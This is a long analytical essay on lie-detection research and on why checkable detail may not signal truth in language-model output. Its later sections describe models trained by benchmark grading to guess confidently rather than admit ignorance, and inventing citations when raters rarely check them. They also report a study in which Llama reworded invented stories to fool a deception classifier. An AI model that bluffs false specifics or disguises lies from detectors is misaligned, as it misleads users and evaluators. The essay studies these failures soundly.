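In another experiment they describe, participants planned in advance how they would use checkable details in a false account. Those whose story took place in an open café came up with 30 per cent more of these details than those whose story was set at a closed bank. Even a liar can mention plenty of plausible people and transactions in a café.

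### Lies that are mostly true

Most experiments ask liars to invent a whole episode. Outside the laboratory, people often tell a mostly true story and change only the part that matters, which psychologists call embedding a lie. In two studies of how liars build their stories, 67 and 86 per cent of the liars said they had used events from their own past.

Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, collected embedded lies on a larger scale. They asked 1,042 people to write a true account of an event from the past two years, such as a car accident, a job interview or a missed deadline. Each person also wrote a false version designed to gain an advantage, for example a bigger insurance payment, and marked the lies in it.

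Lies made up only about a third of the words in an average false account. Speakers based 46 per cent of these lies on their own experience, imagined 34 per cent, and took most of the rest from other people's experiences.

One participant described driving home with her mother and her dog when a man of about 60 ignored a stop sign and hit the car. In the false version, written to increase the claim, she added that the crash badly hurt her mother's leg. Checking the true parts of an account like this makes the claimant look more honest. An investigator could confirm the collision, the junction, the other driver and the passenger, and still pay for an injury that never happened.

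The true and false versions did not differ overall on the measures based on reality monitoring or on those based on the verifiability approach. They did differ for some events, but not always in the same direction. The combined reality monitoring score was higher in true accounts of cheating in an exam (*d* = 0.52) but higher in false accounts of getting a speeding fine (*d* = −0.62). The false versions were also slightly longer, averaging 145 words compared with 132, perhaps because participants were told to add false information.

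This evidence is weakest on checkable details, because software counted only names, times, places and quantities. A trained coder would also count "my mom" in the passenger seat as an identifiable witness. The study therefore shows that a quick automatic count fails on embedded lies, and makes it likely that careful human coding would struggle too.

More sophisticated software also had trouble. The best of several language models that Loconte and Kleinberg trained on these accounts classified 64 per cent of them correctly. An older model, which had scored 79 per cent on other collections of truths and lies, scored only 56 per cent on these. It still classified 76 per cent of the true accounts correctly, but only 35 per cent of the false ones.

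Accounts may not even divide neatly into true and false. In an earlier study they describe, people wrote about their friends, either honestly or deceptively, and then marked what was false. The deceptive texts were 37 per cent false, and the honest ones 29 per cent.

### Details that anyone could supply

A simple count treats all details alike, although some are much easier to invent than others. Vrij and colleagues distinguish complications, which suggest truth, from common-knowledge details, which suggest lying. A complication makes the story less straightforward, such as missing a friend at first because he was waiting at another entrance. Liars tend to keep their stories simple and may not think of such things. A common-knowledge detail is what anybody would expect of the occasion. Someone who has never been inside the National Museum could say "We spent a couple of hours at the National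 Museum", but a coder who counts details would count the time and the place as two signs of honesty.

In their meta-analysis, truth tellers gave more complications than liars (*d* = 0.58, from 18 samples) and fewer common-knowledge details (*d* = −0.40, from 12 samples). Complications distinguished the two groups slightly better than total detail did (*d* = 0.45). A plain count of details could be weaker partly because it treats common-knowledge details, as well as complications, as evidence of honesty.

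These findings should be read with the same caution as the early work on checkable details. Every study came from Vrij's laboratory, and the results agreed more closely than is usual in psychology. Vrij and colleagues think this could reflect small samples or a narrow range of scenarios. Most participants described a trip or a memorable event, for which a liar can easily supply familiar details such as museums and beaches. In the experiments on the detailedness heuristic, judges who considered both complications and detail did worse than those who considered detail alone.

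Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, compared 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels by verified travellers with 800 fake ones by paid writers. They trained a simple statistical model to tell the two apart by individual words, and kept the words that helped every time they repeated the training on a different part of the data. "Street", "river", "floor", "bathroom" and "quiet" pointed to genuine reviews, while "Chicago", "hotel", "luxury" and "vacation" pointed to fakes. In a second set of reviews, from Houston, New York and Los Angeles, city names were again among the strongest signs of a fake.

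A liar can safely name the city a hotel is in, because even people who have never stayed there know it, though the name is as specific and as easy to check as any other detail in a review. To write that the bathroom was small or that the river side was quiet, a fake reviewer would have to find out or guess, and a guest who had stayed there could contradict her. One exception is the word "Michigan", which also pointed to genuine reviews, presumably because of Michigan Avenue, even though anyone can find that street on a map.

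Qu and colleagues suggest that fake reviewers repeat a hotel's full name, including the city, to promote the brand. They got such explanations by asking language models to guess why each word was useful, then tested whether the guesses helped to classify reviews. All four models did better with the guesses, by two to five percentage points. This result supports the patterns, but it doesn't show why the fake reviewers wrote as they did.

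An investigator therefore needs to ask both whether somebody could check a detail and whether a liar would have had trouble supplying it. In the café alibi, a man who was somewhere else would have had trouble supplying the card payment, but he could easily have named the café.

### Whether lying leaves traces in text at all

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) doubt that any feature of written language reliably reveals deception. They suspect that earlier successes in detecting it came from peculiarities in how researchers had collected their texts. They therefore defined a deceptive text as one that argues against its author's own belief, whether or not the argument is correct. Someone who thinks camels store water in their humps would be writing deceptively if she argued, correctly, that they store fat.

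They collected about 2,800 short arguments, in German and English, on questions of this kind. In the two later collections, each person first committed to a belief and explained it, then argued both for and against it. To raise the stakes, the researchers told participants that the arguments would appear in a public forum and that convincing ones would earn a bonus.

Velutharambath and colleagues then measured dozens of features that earlier researchers had linked to lying, including length, vocabulary, emotion and words for time and space. None had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections. Language models and other programs that performed well on older collections did little better than chance on these.

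Four older collections in English did contain some significant correlations, but they were weak and inconsistent. For instance, a standard measure of how authentic a text sounds was higher in truthful opinions but also in deceptive stories about personal plans. Results for the hotel reviews were also inconsistent, though less so. The model that Qu and colleagues trained on single words scored 0.88 out of 1 on Chicago hotels and 0.70 on hotels in the other three cities.

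"Weak" means something slightly different here than in forensic psychology. Across all seven collections, the correlations ran from about −0.2 to 0.3. The pooled *d* of 0.49 for checkable details falls inside that range, since it corresponds to a correlation of 0.24 in an even mix of truths and lies. So the two fields disagree less about the size of the best signs than their language suggests, and their larger disagreement is about whether the same sign will work on the next set of texts.

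The new collections are also a poor test of checkable detail. An argument about camels, for example, gives the writer no occasion to mention companions, witnesses or receipts. The writers also had nothing serious to lose. The study is good evidence against the idea that lying has a general style that shows up in any text, but it doesn't show whether a suspect with a false alibi will avoid naming a witness.

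Even with alibis, investigators can't assume that honest people everywhere give similar amounts of detail. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which people speaking a second language gave simpler, less detailed accounts even when telling the truth. An investigator who used a threshold for detail based on native speakers could wrongly suspect an honest person who was struggling to find words. Details of time and place can also mean different things in different cultures.

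### One statement at a time

A *d* of 0.5 is easy to detect in large groups. If an insurer compared 200 honest claims with 200 false ones, the difference between the averages would be about five times its standard error, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

The number of checkable details is weak evidence of whether a single claim is honest. With a *d* of 0.5, the scores for honest and false claims overlap by about 80 per cent. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with equal spread, and half of all claims are false, a claim with the average number of details for an honest claim has a 53 per cent chance of being honest, compared with 47 per cent for a claim with the average number for a false one. Even a claim one standard deviation above the honest average has only a 65 per cent chance.

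Real counts of checkable details do not fit a bell curve neatly. In the replication, the standard deviation of the truth tellers' counts (8.4) was larger than their average (7.2), so a few of them gave a great many details and plenty gave very few. An honest student who had spent the quarter-hour alone could easily have given fewer checkable details than the average thief.

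## The argument that detail stops signalling truth when a language model writes

Among people, checkable detail is some evidence of truth because a truthful speaker and a liar are in different positions. A language model is in much the same position whether its answer is true or false, and this is why detail might stop being a sign of truth when a model writes. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

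1. Among people, true statements contain more checkable detail than false ones, because liars lack the memory, must work to invent, and risk exposure.
2. None of these reasons applies to a model, and nothing else makes its true answers more detailed than its false ones.
3. Readers judge a model's answers by their detail, as they would judge a person's.
4. Readers therefore believe a model's detailed answers more than they should, including the false ones.

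All three premises are empirical. Psychologists have measured the difference in checkable detail between people's lies and their true accounts, though they still argue about its size and cause. Researchers also need to measure how detailed a model's false answers are and how readers judge them. Reasoning about how models work can explain why false answers might be as detailed as true ones, but it can't show that they are.

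The argument doesn't require a model to intend to deceive anyone. A liar says something he believes to be false, and investigators use forensic methods to look for traces of that. But a reader deciding whether to believe an answer only needs to know how often answers with this much detail are true. If detailed answers are false as often as vague ones, the detail doesn't help her decide, whatever produced it.

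### Memory, effort and exposure

A woman who paid for two coffees can remember paying, but a language model has no experience of the events it describes, so even its true answers don't come from a memory in Johnson and Raye's sense. It has learned patterns from text, and it writes true and false dates the same way, by calculating a probability for each possible next token and picking a likely one.

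Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked inside two small models to see whether the process is the same. They gave each model 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked information about the subject from reaching the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted. A large shift meant the model had relied on what it had learned about the subject.

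In one of the models, LLaMA-3-8B, 16 per cent of the wrong answers relied on the subject more heavily than the average correct answer. "Chicago" would be an error of this kind for Obama, since training text often mentions him and the city together. The other 84 per cent were more like answering "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, about whom the model had learned almost nothing. Programs that used the model's internal activity to detect errors could hardly distinguish Chicago-type errors from correct answers (AUCs from 0.48 to 0.69), but they detected Portland-type errors well (0.86 to 0.93). The division is rough, because the cut-off was the average for correct answers and some of those must fall below it too. Still, the claim that models produce true and false details by the same process looks too strong for most of these errors.

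Other researchers have found similar internal signals. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies patterns of activity that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Changing these patterns could make a model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to flag fabricated names, dates and citations as a model writes them.

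A reader sees none of this activity. The wrong answers "Portland" and "Chicago" are as specific as the right one, "Honolulu". The argument therefore needs only the weaker claim that differences inside the model don't show up as differences in detail in the text. A developer could use a classifier like the ones Obeso and colleagues trained to highlight doubtful names, but the reader would then be relying on the highlighting rather than the detail.

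Many answers also mix true and false details. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model, Gemma-2 2B, got at least one fact right and at least one wrong for 1,865 of 3,669 subjects. Such a model could surround a false detail with true ones that survive a check, like a claimant who adds an invented injury to an account of a real car crash.

Lying is also usually harder mental work than telling the truth, although Velutharambath and colleagues note that this shows more in speech than in writing. A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, so a false date is no more work to produce than a true one. If the model can search the web, a true detail may even take more work than an invented one. An honest witness already knows the details from being there, but the model has to search for a real trial and read about it. Inventing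 Hartwell and Lindqvist takes only a line of text.

A suspect has reason to fear being caught in a lie because he could go to prison, whereas a chatbot loses nothing when a user discovers that a citation is false. The penalty can fall instead on people who trust the false citation, as in a case that Kalai and Vempala mention in their work on false statements by models. Lawyers submitted legal research containing invented cases, which they believed were real, and had to pay a $5,000 fine.

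People also invent precise details when being caught would do them little harm. A student who doesn't know a date may well make one up if wrong answers lose no marks. The argument therefore depends less on the writer being a machine than on its facing no penalty for a false detail.

### Why models produce false specifics

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that a model can produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Developers first train a model to predict text, and good predictions are calibrated. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 per cent of those days. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence saying that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictor should give sentences like this some probability, because people write them.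 But if a model makes one up, it will almost certainly be false, because most of the lunches it could describe never happened.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as its main example of the argument. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing found that the share of one-off items in a sample estimates how often the next item will be new. So about 20 per cent of further mentions would give a birthday missing from the training text, and a calibrated model should produce such birthdays about as often. But nobody can work out a birthday from a name, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of those birthdays will be false.

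Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this in which the model answers questions and may reply "I don't know". With at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here *s* is the share of training examples that are one-offs, *m* is the number of wrong answers available for each question, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. In the birthday example, the two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so at least 18 per cent minus δ of the answers must be wrong. Kalai and Vempala's original formula would guarantee nothing here, because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays, that product is 300/364, or more than 80 percentage points.

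In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the idea in controlled simulations. The rate of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once. When they gave extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples, the models became less well calibrated and in some cases produced half as many falsehoods.

These results do not make falsehoods inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is badly calibrated. Later training can also make a model less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without one of the original proof's assumptions, the error term grows with the size of the training text until the formula guarantees nothing.

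The mathematics also does not explain every kind of invention. Kalai and Vempala say that it gives no reason for a model to invent references to books and articles, because most publications appear many times in the training text, in catalogues, other papers and their authors' CVs. The imaginary sleep trial by Hartwell and Lindqvist therefore needs another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possibility, since even a very large model has to store a great deal besides titles.

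### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues asked the large language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since he was born in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a title, a university and a year, as a correct answer would, but every title and year was wrong, and only ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon. A coder who counted the details in these answers would have had no reason to rate a correct answer higher.

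After models have learned to predict text, developers train them further, partly to reduce errors like these. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Under this kind of grading, admitting ignorance can never have the highest expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

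This grading also favours precise answers over vague ones. In one of the paper's examples, a student who is unsure of a date writes "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". The vague answer might well be true, but it would probably earn no mark in a test that asks for a date. A suspect with a false alibi has the opposite incentive, because a vague account gives the police less to check.

This account is plausible but mostly theoretical. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing, but they don't show how much of any particular model's behaviour comes from that grading.

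### How much a reader should believe a detailed answer

A simple calculation shows what happens if a reader judges a model's answers as she would judge people's statements. Suppose the amounts of detail in true and false statements follow two bell curves with equal spread, whose averages are *d* standard deviations apart. Let *x* be how far a statement lies above the midpoint between the two averages, again in standard deviations. The true curve is then centred on *d*/2 and the false one on −*d*/2, so the ratio of their heights at *x* is

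exp(−(x − *d*/2)²/2) / exp(−(x + *d*/2)²/2) = exp(*d*·x).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given amount of detail is among true statements than among false ones. The reader multiplies her starting odds that a statement is true by this ratio to get her new odds. The table shows the probability she should then assign to the statement being true if she starts at 50 per cent.

| Difference in detail | Belief at *x* = 1 | Belief at *x* = 2 |
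|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.49 | 62% | 73% |
| *d* = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| *d* = −0.25 | 44% | 38% |

*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* reports a pooled estimate of *d* = 0.49 for people. The other two values are hypothetical. If *d* is 0 for a model's answers, a reader who keeps the human value will be 12 percentage points too confident in an answer one standard deviation above the midpoint. If *d* is −0.25, she will be 18 points too confident.

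The error grows with the amount of detail. At two standard deviations above the average for people's statements, it is 23 points if *d* is 0 and 35 points if *d* is −0.25. A chatbot that fills most of its answers with names and figures could easily reach that level of detail.

The error also depends on how often the model is right. If nine answers in ten are correct, the human value of *d* raises belief only from 90 to about 94 per cent. The error matters most for questions that the model gets wrong about half the time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 produces significantly fewer false answers than earlier models. That is a reason to start with more confidence in its answers, but it doesn't show that its detailed answers are more reliable than the rest.

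Few readers do this arithmetic, and the value of 0.49 comes from accounts of events, not answers to factual questions. But anyone who finds an answer more believable because it includes a precise figure is acting as if *d* were above zero.

For a model, *d* might not be zero even if memory, effort and exposure play no part. A model might give fuller answers on well-documented subjects, where it is also more often right, which would make *d* positive. Or *d* might be negative, because every extra specific is another chance to be wrong. If each specific has a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with three of them is entirely correct 73 per cent of the time, and an answer with ten only 35 per cent. Finding out which effect is larger requires comparing true and false answers.

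### When inventing a detail pays

The liar's dilemma that CREST describes to interviewers can be written as an inequality. Let *w* be the credibility that a false detail gains if nobody exposes it. Let *q* be the chance that somebody does, and *c* the loss that follows, including the credibility gained. Inventing the detail pays on average if

*w* > *q*·*c*.

Suppose the burglar with the café alibi thinks that saying he paid by card would raise his chance of release by 10 percentage points, but that being caught in the lie would then lower it by 60. The lie helps him only if the chance of being caught is below one in six, and the police can easily check with the bank.

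With a model, the gains and losses come from training. Suppose an invented citation raises an answer's chance of winning a comparison from 50 to 60 per cent if the rater doesn't look it up, but lowers it to 10 per cent if she does. Then *w* is 10 points and *c*, the drop from 60 to 10, is 50, so inventing citations improves the overall chance of winning as long as raters expose fewer than one in five. These figures are made up, and it would take experiments to find out how raters really behave. But if *w* does exceed *q*·*c*, training will make invented citations more common, even though the model never calculates the risk.

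Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2022), in *Lie Detection*, develop the suspect's side of this comparison into a fuller model from game theory. A guilty suspect can give a vague statement, which leads to certain conviction, or a precise false one. The precise lie costs him some effort, λ. If the judge checks it, she gets the right result with probability *r*, and if she convicts him after finding it false, he also suffers an extra penalty, π. An acquittal is worth 1 to him and an ordinary conviction 0. From these payoffs, if the judge checked every precise statement and followed the result, lying would pay when

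1 > *r*(1 + π) + λ.

This is the same inequality with the effort of inventing added, where *w* is 1, *q* is *r* and *c* is 1 + π. If checks are right 80 per cent of the time, with a penalty of 0.2 and an effort of 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.06 and there is no incentive to lie. If the penalty and the effort are both zero, it falls to 0.8, which creates an incentive that only a perfect check would remove. On the argument's second premise, a model that nobody penalises for false specifics is roughly in the latter position.

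The theory also implies that a precise statement is weaker evidence of innocence when more guilty people give one. Suppose the judge starts out thinking there is an even chance that the suspect is innocent, and innocent people always give precise statements. If half of guilty people do too, a precise statement raises her belief in his innocence to two in three. If all of them do, it stays at one in two, so precision by itself carries no information, just as detail carries none when *d* is 0.

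### Precise claims are easier to refute

A defender of detail can accept all of this and still prefer a precise answer, because it is easier to check. A reader hardly knows where to start if a chatbot says only that research supports drinking cold water at bedtime, but if it cites the trial by Hartwell and Lindqvist, she can find out within a minute or two that there was no such trial.

Ioannidis and colleagues assume in their theory that checks on precise statements are more reliable than checks on vague ones. Suppose a reader thinks a precise claim and a vague one are each 50 per cent likely to be true, and her checks give the right result nine times in ten for the precise claim but only six times in ten for the vague one. A check will move her to 90 or 10 per cent on the precise claim, but only to 60 or 40 on the vague one. On this view, the reader should value detail because it gives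 her something to check, even if precise claims are no more likely to be true than vague ones.

Training could also make detail a sign of truth again. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalise wrong answers and announce the penalty in the question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a stated level of confidence. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected score of

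*p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). At *t* = 0.5 it is 1 point, and a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of about −0.99, compared with slightly above zero under ordinary grading.

Like the information protocol, the announcement warns whoever is answering that errors will count against them. The warning works on people mainly because truth tellers add checkable details, whereas the penalty should work on a model mainly by removing false ones. If a model trained this way gave a date only when it had at least a 75 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise answered vaguely, a precise date would again be evidence of truth. This may be the best answer to the argument, because graders would have done the checking during training and even readers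 who never looked anything up would benefit.

It does depend on graders who can recognise a false detail. A benchmark about birthdays comes with the right answers, but a rater who compares two replies to a medical question has to find them herself. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used to grade benchmarks sometimes mark incorrect bluffs as correct.

Harsher penalties may not make up for weak checks. In the theory of Ioannidis and colleagues, once the threat of a check stops guilty suspects from always lying, a higher penalty leads the judge to check less often and doesn't make the suspects' precise statements more believable. More reliable checks do make guilty suspects lie less. The comparison with language models is loose, because a training procedure doesn't anticipate a rater's decisions as a suspect anticipates a judge's. But it gives developers some reason to spend money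 on better checking before they raise the penalty.

Even with perfect graders, a model can learn to withhold false specifics only if something in its processing distinguishes them from true ones. Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions they had answered wrongly and answer those they had got right. After training, a model refused 82 per cent of the questions that had produced Portland-type errors, but only 33 per cent of those that had produced Chicago-type errors. Chicago-type errors made up 1 per cent of LLaMA's answers about the least popular subjects and 14 per cent of its answers about the most popular. Larger models may do better, but this evidence suggests that training would more easily stop a model from inventing a birthplace for an unknown woman than from giving the wrong one for a president, though a reader could check the president's far more easily.

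## Whether false text from a model is as detailed as true text

Researchers could test whether a model gives more detail when it is right than when it is wrong by collecting true and false answers from it and counting the checkable details in each, as coders do with alibis. Most researchers have tested something less direct. For example, psychologists who study lying have had a model reword people's true and invented stories.

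### Rewording lies and truths

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and a model to reword a short personal story until an automatic lie detector changed its verdict. The detector was a classifier trained to tell recalled stories from invented ones, using 4,542 examples from a collection called Hippocorpus. Some of the writers had recalled events from their own lives, and others had made up stories from short summaries of those events. The classifier correctly sorted 78 per cent of 505 further stories. A "lie" here is a story invented on request, with nothing at stake.

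For the main experiment, Pfründer and colleagues used only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80 per cent confidence. Each participant reworded one story in up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt. The new version had to keep the original meaning, read naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. The researchers gave the model, Llama 3.3, the same instructions. They then excluded inattentive participants, model versions that were too short, and the 70 human versions that least matched a summary of the original story. This left 501 sequences of attempts, 223 by people and 278 by the model.

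| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that the classifier came to accept as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that it came to reject as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Attempts needed to reach the best version of a lie | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Change in reality monitoring score, lie to truth | +0.81 | +2.26 |
| Change in reality monitoring score, truth to lie | −2.96 | +2.57 |

People succeeded about half the time, whether they wanted a story to look true or false. They raised the reality monitoring score to make it look true and lowered it to make it look false, in line with the theory. Pfründer and colleagues infer that people have a working idea of how lies read, even if they can't put it into words. The model's score rose in both cases. Two other models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, also shifted the classifier's confidence more on lies than on truths, though the difference was smaller for Qwen (35 points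 on lies and 17 on truths, compared with 60 and 10 for Llama).

Any rewording by the model might have made a story look true to this classifier, so the researchers had Llama paraphrase the same stories once each, without any mention of lying. The classifier labelled 35.4 per cent of the paraphrased lies as true, compared with 53.8 per cent after one attempt when the model was told to make them look true. Almost no truths came to look like lies under either instruction (0.8 and 0.0 per cent). Plain paraphrase therefore achieved about two-thirds of the effect. Some of that may be regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked stories on which the classifier was unusually confident. Even so, asking a chatbot only to tidy up a false alibi may make a classifier more likely to label it true.

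True and invented stories still differed after the model reworded them, and the classifier had an AUC of 0.77. It failed to classify individual stories correctly because the rewording had moved most of the lies past its cut-off. When people reworded the stories, the AUC fell further, to 0.59, because people could also make truths look false.

These verdicts come from a single program trained on one collection, Hippocorpus. When Pfründer and colleagues tried it on other material, it classified only 57 per cent of hotel reviews and 59 per cent of statements from real trials correctly. So "looks true" here means roughly "looks like a recalled story in Hippocorpus", and the verdicts don't show whether human readers also find reworded lies more believable.

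### What happened to the checkable details

The supplement to the paper shows that the higher reality monitoring score mostly did not reflect richer detail. Software calculated the score by adding the percentages of perceptual words, emotional words, and words for space, motion and time, then subtracting the percentage of words about thinking. It also counted the separate names, times, places and quantities in each story, much as Loconte and Kleinberg did in their study of embedded lies.

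| Average change per story | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual words (percentage points) | +0.23 | +0.59 |
| Words for space, motion and time (points) | −0.59 | −2.05 |
| Emotional words (points, by subtraction) | −0.12 | +2.08 |
| Words about thinking (points) | +0.26 | −1.77 |
| Reality monitoring score | −0.74 | +2.39 |
| Named times (number) | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| Named quantities (number) | +0.02 | −0.21 |
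| Named people (number) | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Named places (number) | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The model's score rose because its versions had more emotional words and fewer words about thinking. Perceptual words increased a little, but words for space, motion and time fell by more than three times that amount. The score therefore rose on feelings and thinking, the two weakest criteria in the meta-analysis by Gancedo and colleagues, and fell on a group that includes time, the strongest criterion. A coder who looked only for times and places might well have scored the model's versions lower than the originals.

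Checkable detail fell in the model's versions on all four counts of named items, although the changes for people and places were close to zero. In total, the model's versions lost about 0.9 of these items per story, in texts of little more than 100 words, while people's versions lost about 0.3. Pfründer and colleagues tested whether the model's changes differed from people's, not from zero, but the difference was clear for times and quantities. The classifier still came to accept nine in ten of the lies, so it can't have relied much on this kind of detail.

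In one of the invented stories, the writer picks up a niece "around 9am" and they have a breakfast of waffles with whipped cream and blueberries at a restaurant called Pine State Biscuit. In the model's version, they are "savoring the treat" and leave with full bellies, but the time is missing. An investigator could have asked the restaurant about customers just after nine, but without the time she would have to go through a whole day of receipts. The classifier's confidence that the story was a lie dropped from 84 to 50 per cent with the model's version. A human participant kept the time and made the story chattier, and the classifier judged it true on the first attempt.

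The researchers' check on meaning would probably not have caught the missing hour, because readers compared each new version with a three-sentence summary of the original. A summary that short seldom includes details such as the time somebody had breakfast.

Of the people who succeeded, 31 per cent said their main strategy was changing the details, compared with 12 per cent of those who failed. One person reported cutting specifics such as the food and making the pronouns vaguer. The model's descriptions of its own strategy were all mainly about emotion or authenticity rather than details. Such descriptions can be inaccurate, but these fit the word counts.

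When reworded, true stories also lost more named times and quantities than invented ones. Averaged over people and model, true stories lost 0.66 times and 0.25 quantities, while invented ones lost 0.35 and 0.01. Rewording could therefore narrow any gap in checkable detail between the original true and invented stories. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two kinds of story were reworded under opposite instructions.

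None of this shows how a model behaves when it makes up the facts. A person had decided whether each story was true before the model saw it, and the model was told to keep the core facts and the length, which left little room for new names. A model free to invent an alibi could easily add a card payment and a friend called Daniel Osei.

### Invented replies and invented hotel stays

*Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the question by comparing false and true replies in three collections of conversations. The researchers measured narrativity, or how much a text reads like a story, with a program trained to distinguish stories from other writing using Reddit posts that other researchers had labelled. The program scores each reply from 0 to 1.

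In *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023) compared hotel reviews by ChatGPT with reviews by people. ChatGPT has never stayed in a hotel, so they regard any review it writes as inherently deceptive. Its reviews were more descriptive, more emotional and harder to read than people's. A personal blog, *Paper Reading* (2023), reports the averages from a rerun of the analysis on the data for 1,200 reviews of 20 hotels. It is not a strong source, but its figures agree with the researchers' own summary.

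The table gives both comparisons as values of *d*, calculated from the averages and spreads.

| Comparison | True text | False text | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrativity, replies by people | 0.518 | 0.620 | −0.56 |
| Narrativity, replies by people and older models | 0.561 | 0.658 | −0.52 |
| Narrativity, false replies by ChatGPT and their correct counterparts | 0.638 | 0.655 | −0.11 |
| Adjectives, genuine reviews by people and invented ones by ChatGPT | 9.1 | 11.6 | −0.79 |

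Every value is negative because the false text scored higher each time. These values do not measure checkable detail, so they don't show that a reader who used it as a sign of truth would do worse than chance. The comparisons also have other problems.

The largest difference in narrativity comes from replies that people wrote. For ChatGPT the difference is tiny, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.47 by the conversion formula, which is close to guessing. In the top quarter of scores, the correct replies were slightly more story-like than the false ones.

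In the collection written by people, the "true" replies also included generic and uncooperative ones. Someone who answers a question with a pleasantry says nothing false but doesn't tell a story either. This could produce much of the difference even if false replies are no richer than true replies that answer the question. In addition, Sui and colleagues scored how story-like a reply was, and a story can lack checkable detail, as one about a sad king in a far-off land might.

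The effect is stronger in the hotel reviews. Among people, genuine guests used more adjectives than those paid or instructed to lie (9.1 against 8.1), so description was a mild sign of truth. ChatGPT used more than either group. A reader who compared a genuine review with one by ChatGPT and trusted the one with more adjectives would be right only about 29 per cent of the time.

This comparison varies both the writer and whether the text is true. When Pfründer and colleagues had Llama reword stories, adjectives also became more common, by about two percentage points, and the increase was much the same for true and invented stories. This suggests that these models tend to use a lot of description, whatever they are writing about. Adjectives are also easy to supply without knowing anything about the subject, like "luxury" in the fake reviews that Qu and colleagues studied.

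*MAiDE-up* (2024) compares 10,000 real hotel reviews with 10,000 written by a GPT model, in ten languages, and also finds noticeable differences in style and structure. Such differences can help a program tell whether a person or a model wrote a review, but they don't help anyone decide which of a chatbot's answers to believe, since the same model wrote all of them.

In model text, descriptive richness may even increase as checkable detail decreases, as happened in the breakfast story. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which an early version of ChatGPT tended to give long and detailed answers, while specific references and web addresses were among the signs of human writing. Newer models readily give references when a user asks for them, and researchers have checked whether those references are accurate.

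### How often a model's cited claims fail

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models difficult questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. They told the models to cite a source for their factual claims, and a second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. For every subject except programming, a program split the answers into individual claims. A model judge searched the web for each reference and read the source, in full where possible, to check whether it supported the claim.

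A claim failed if the reference was wrong or if the source did not support what the model had written. To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with them on 97 per cent of the references and 88 per cent of the content decisions. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so for those Fan and colleagues measured the share of answers that contained at least one invented software package, function or similar error.

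| Failure rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

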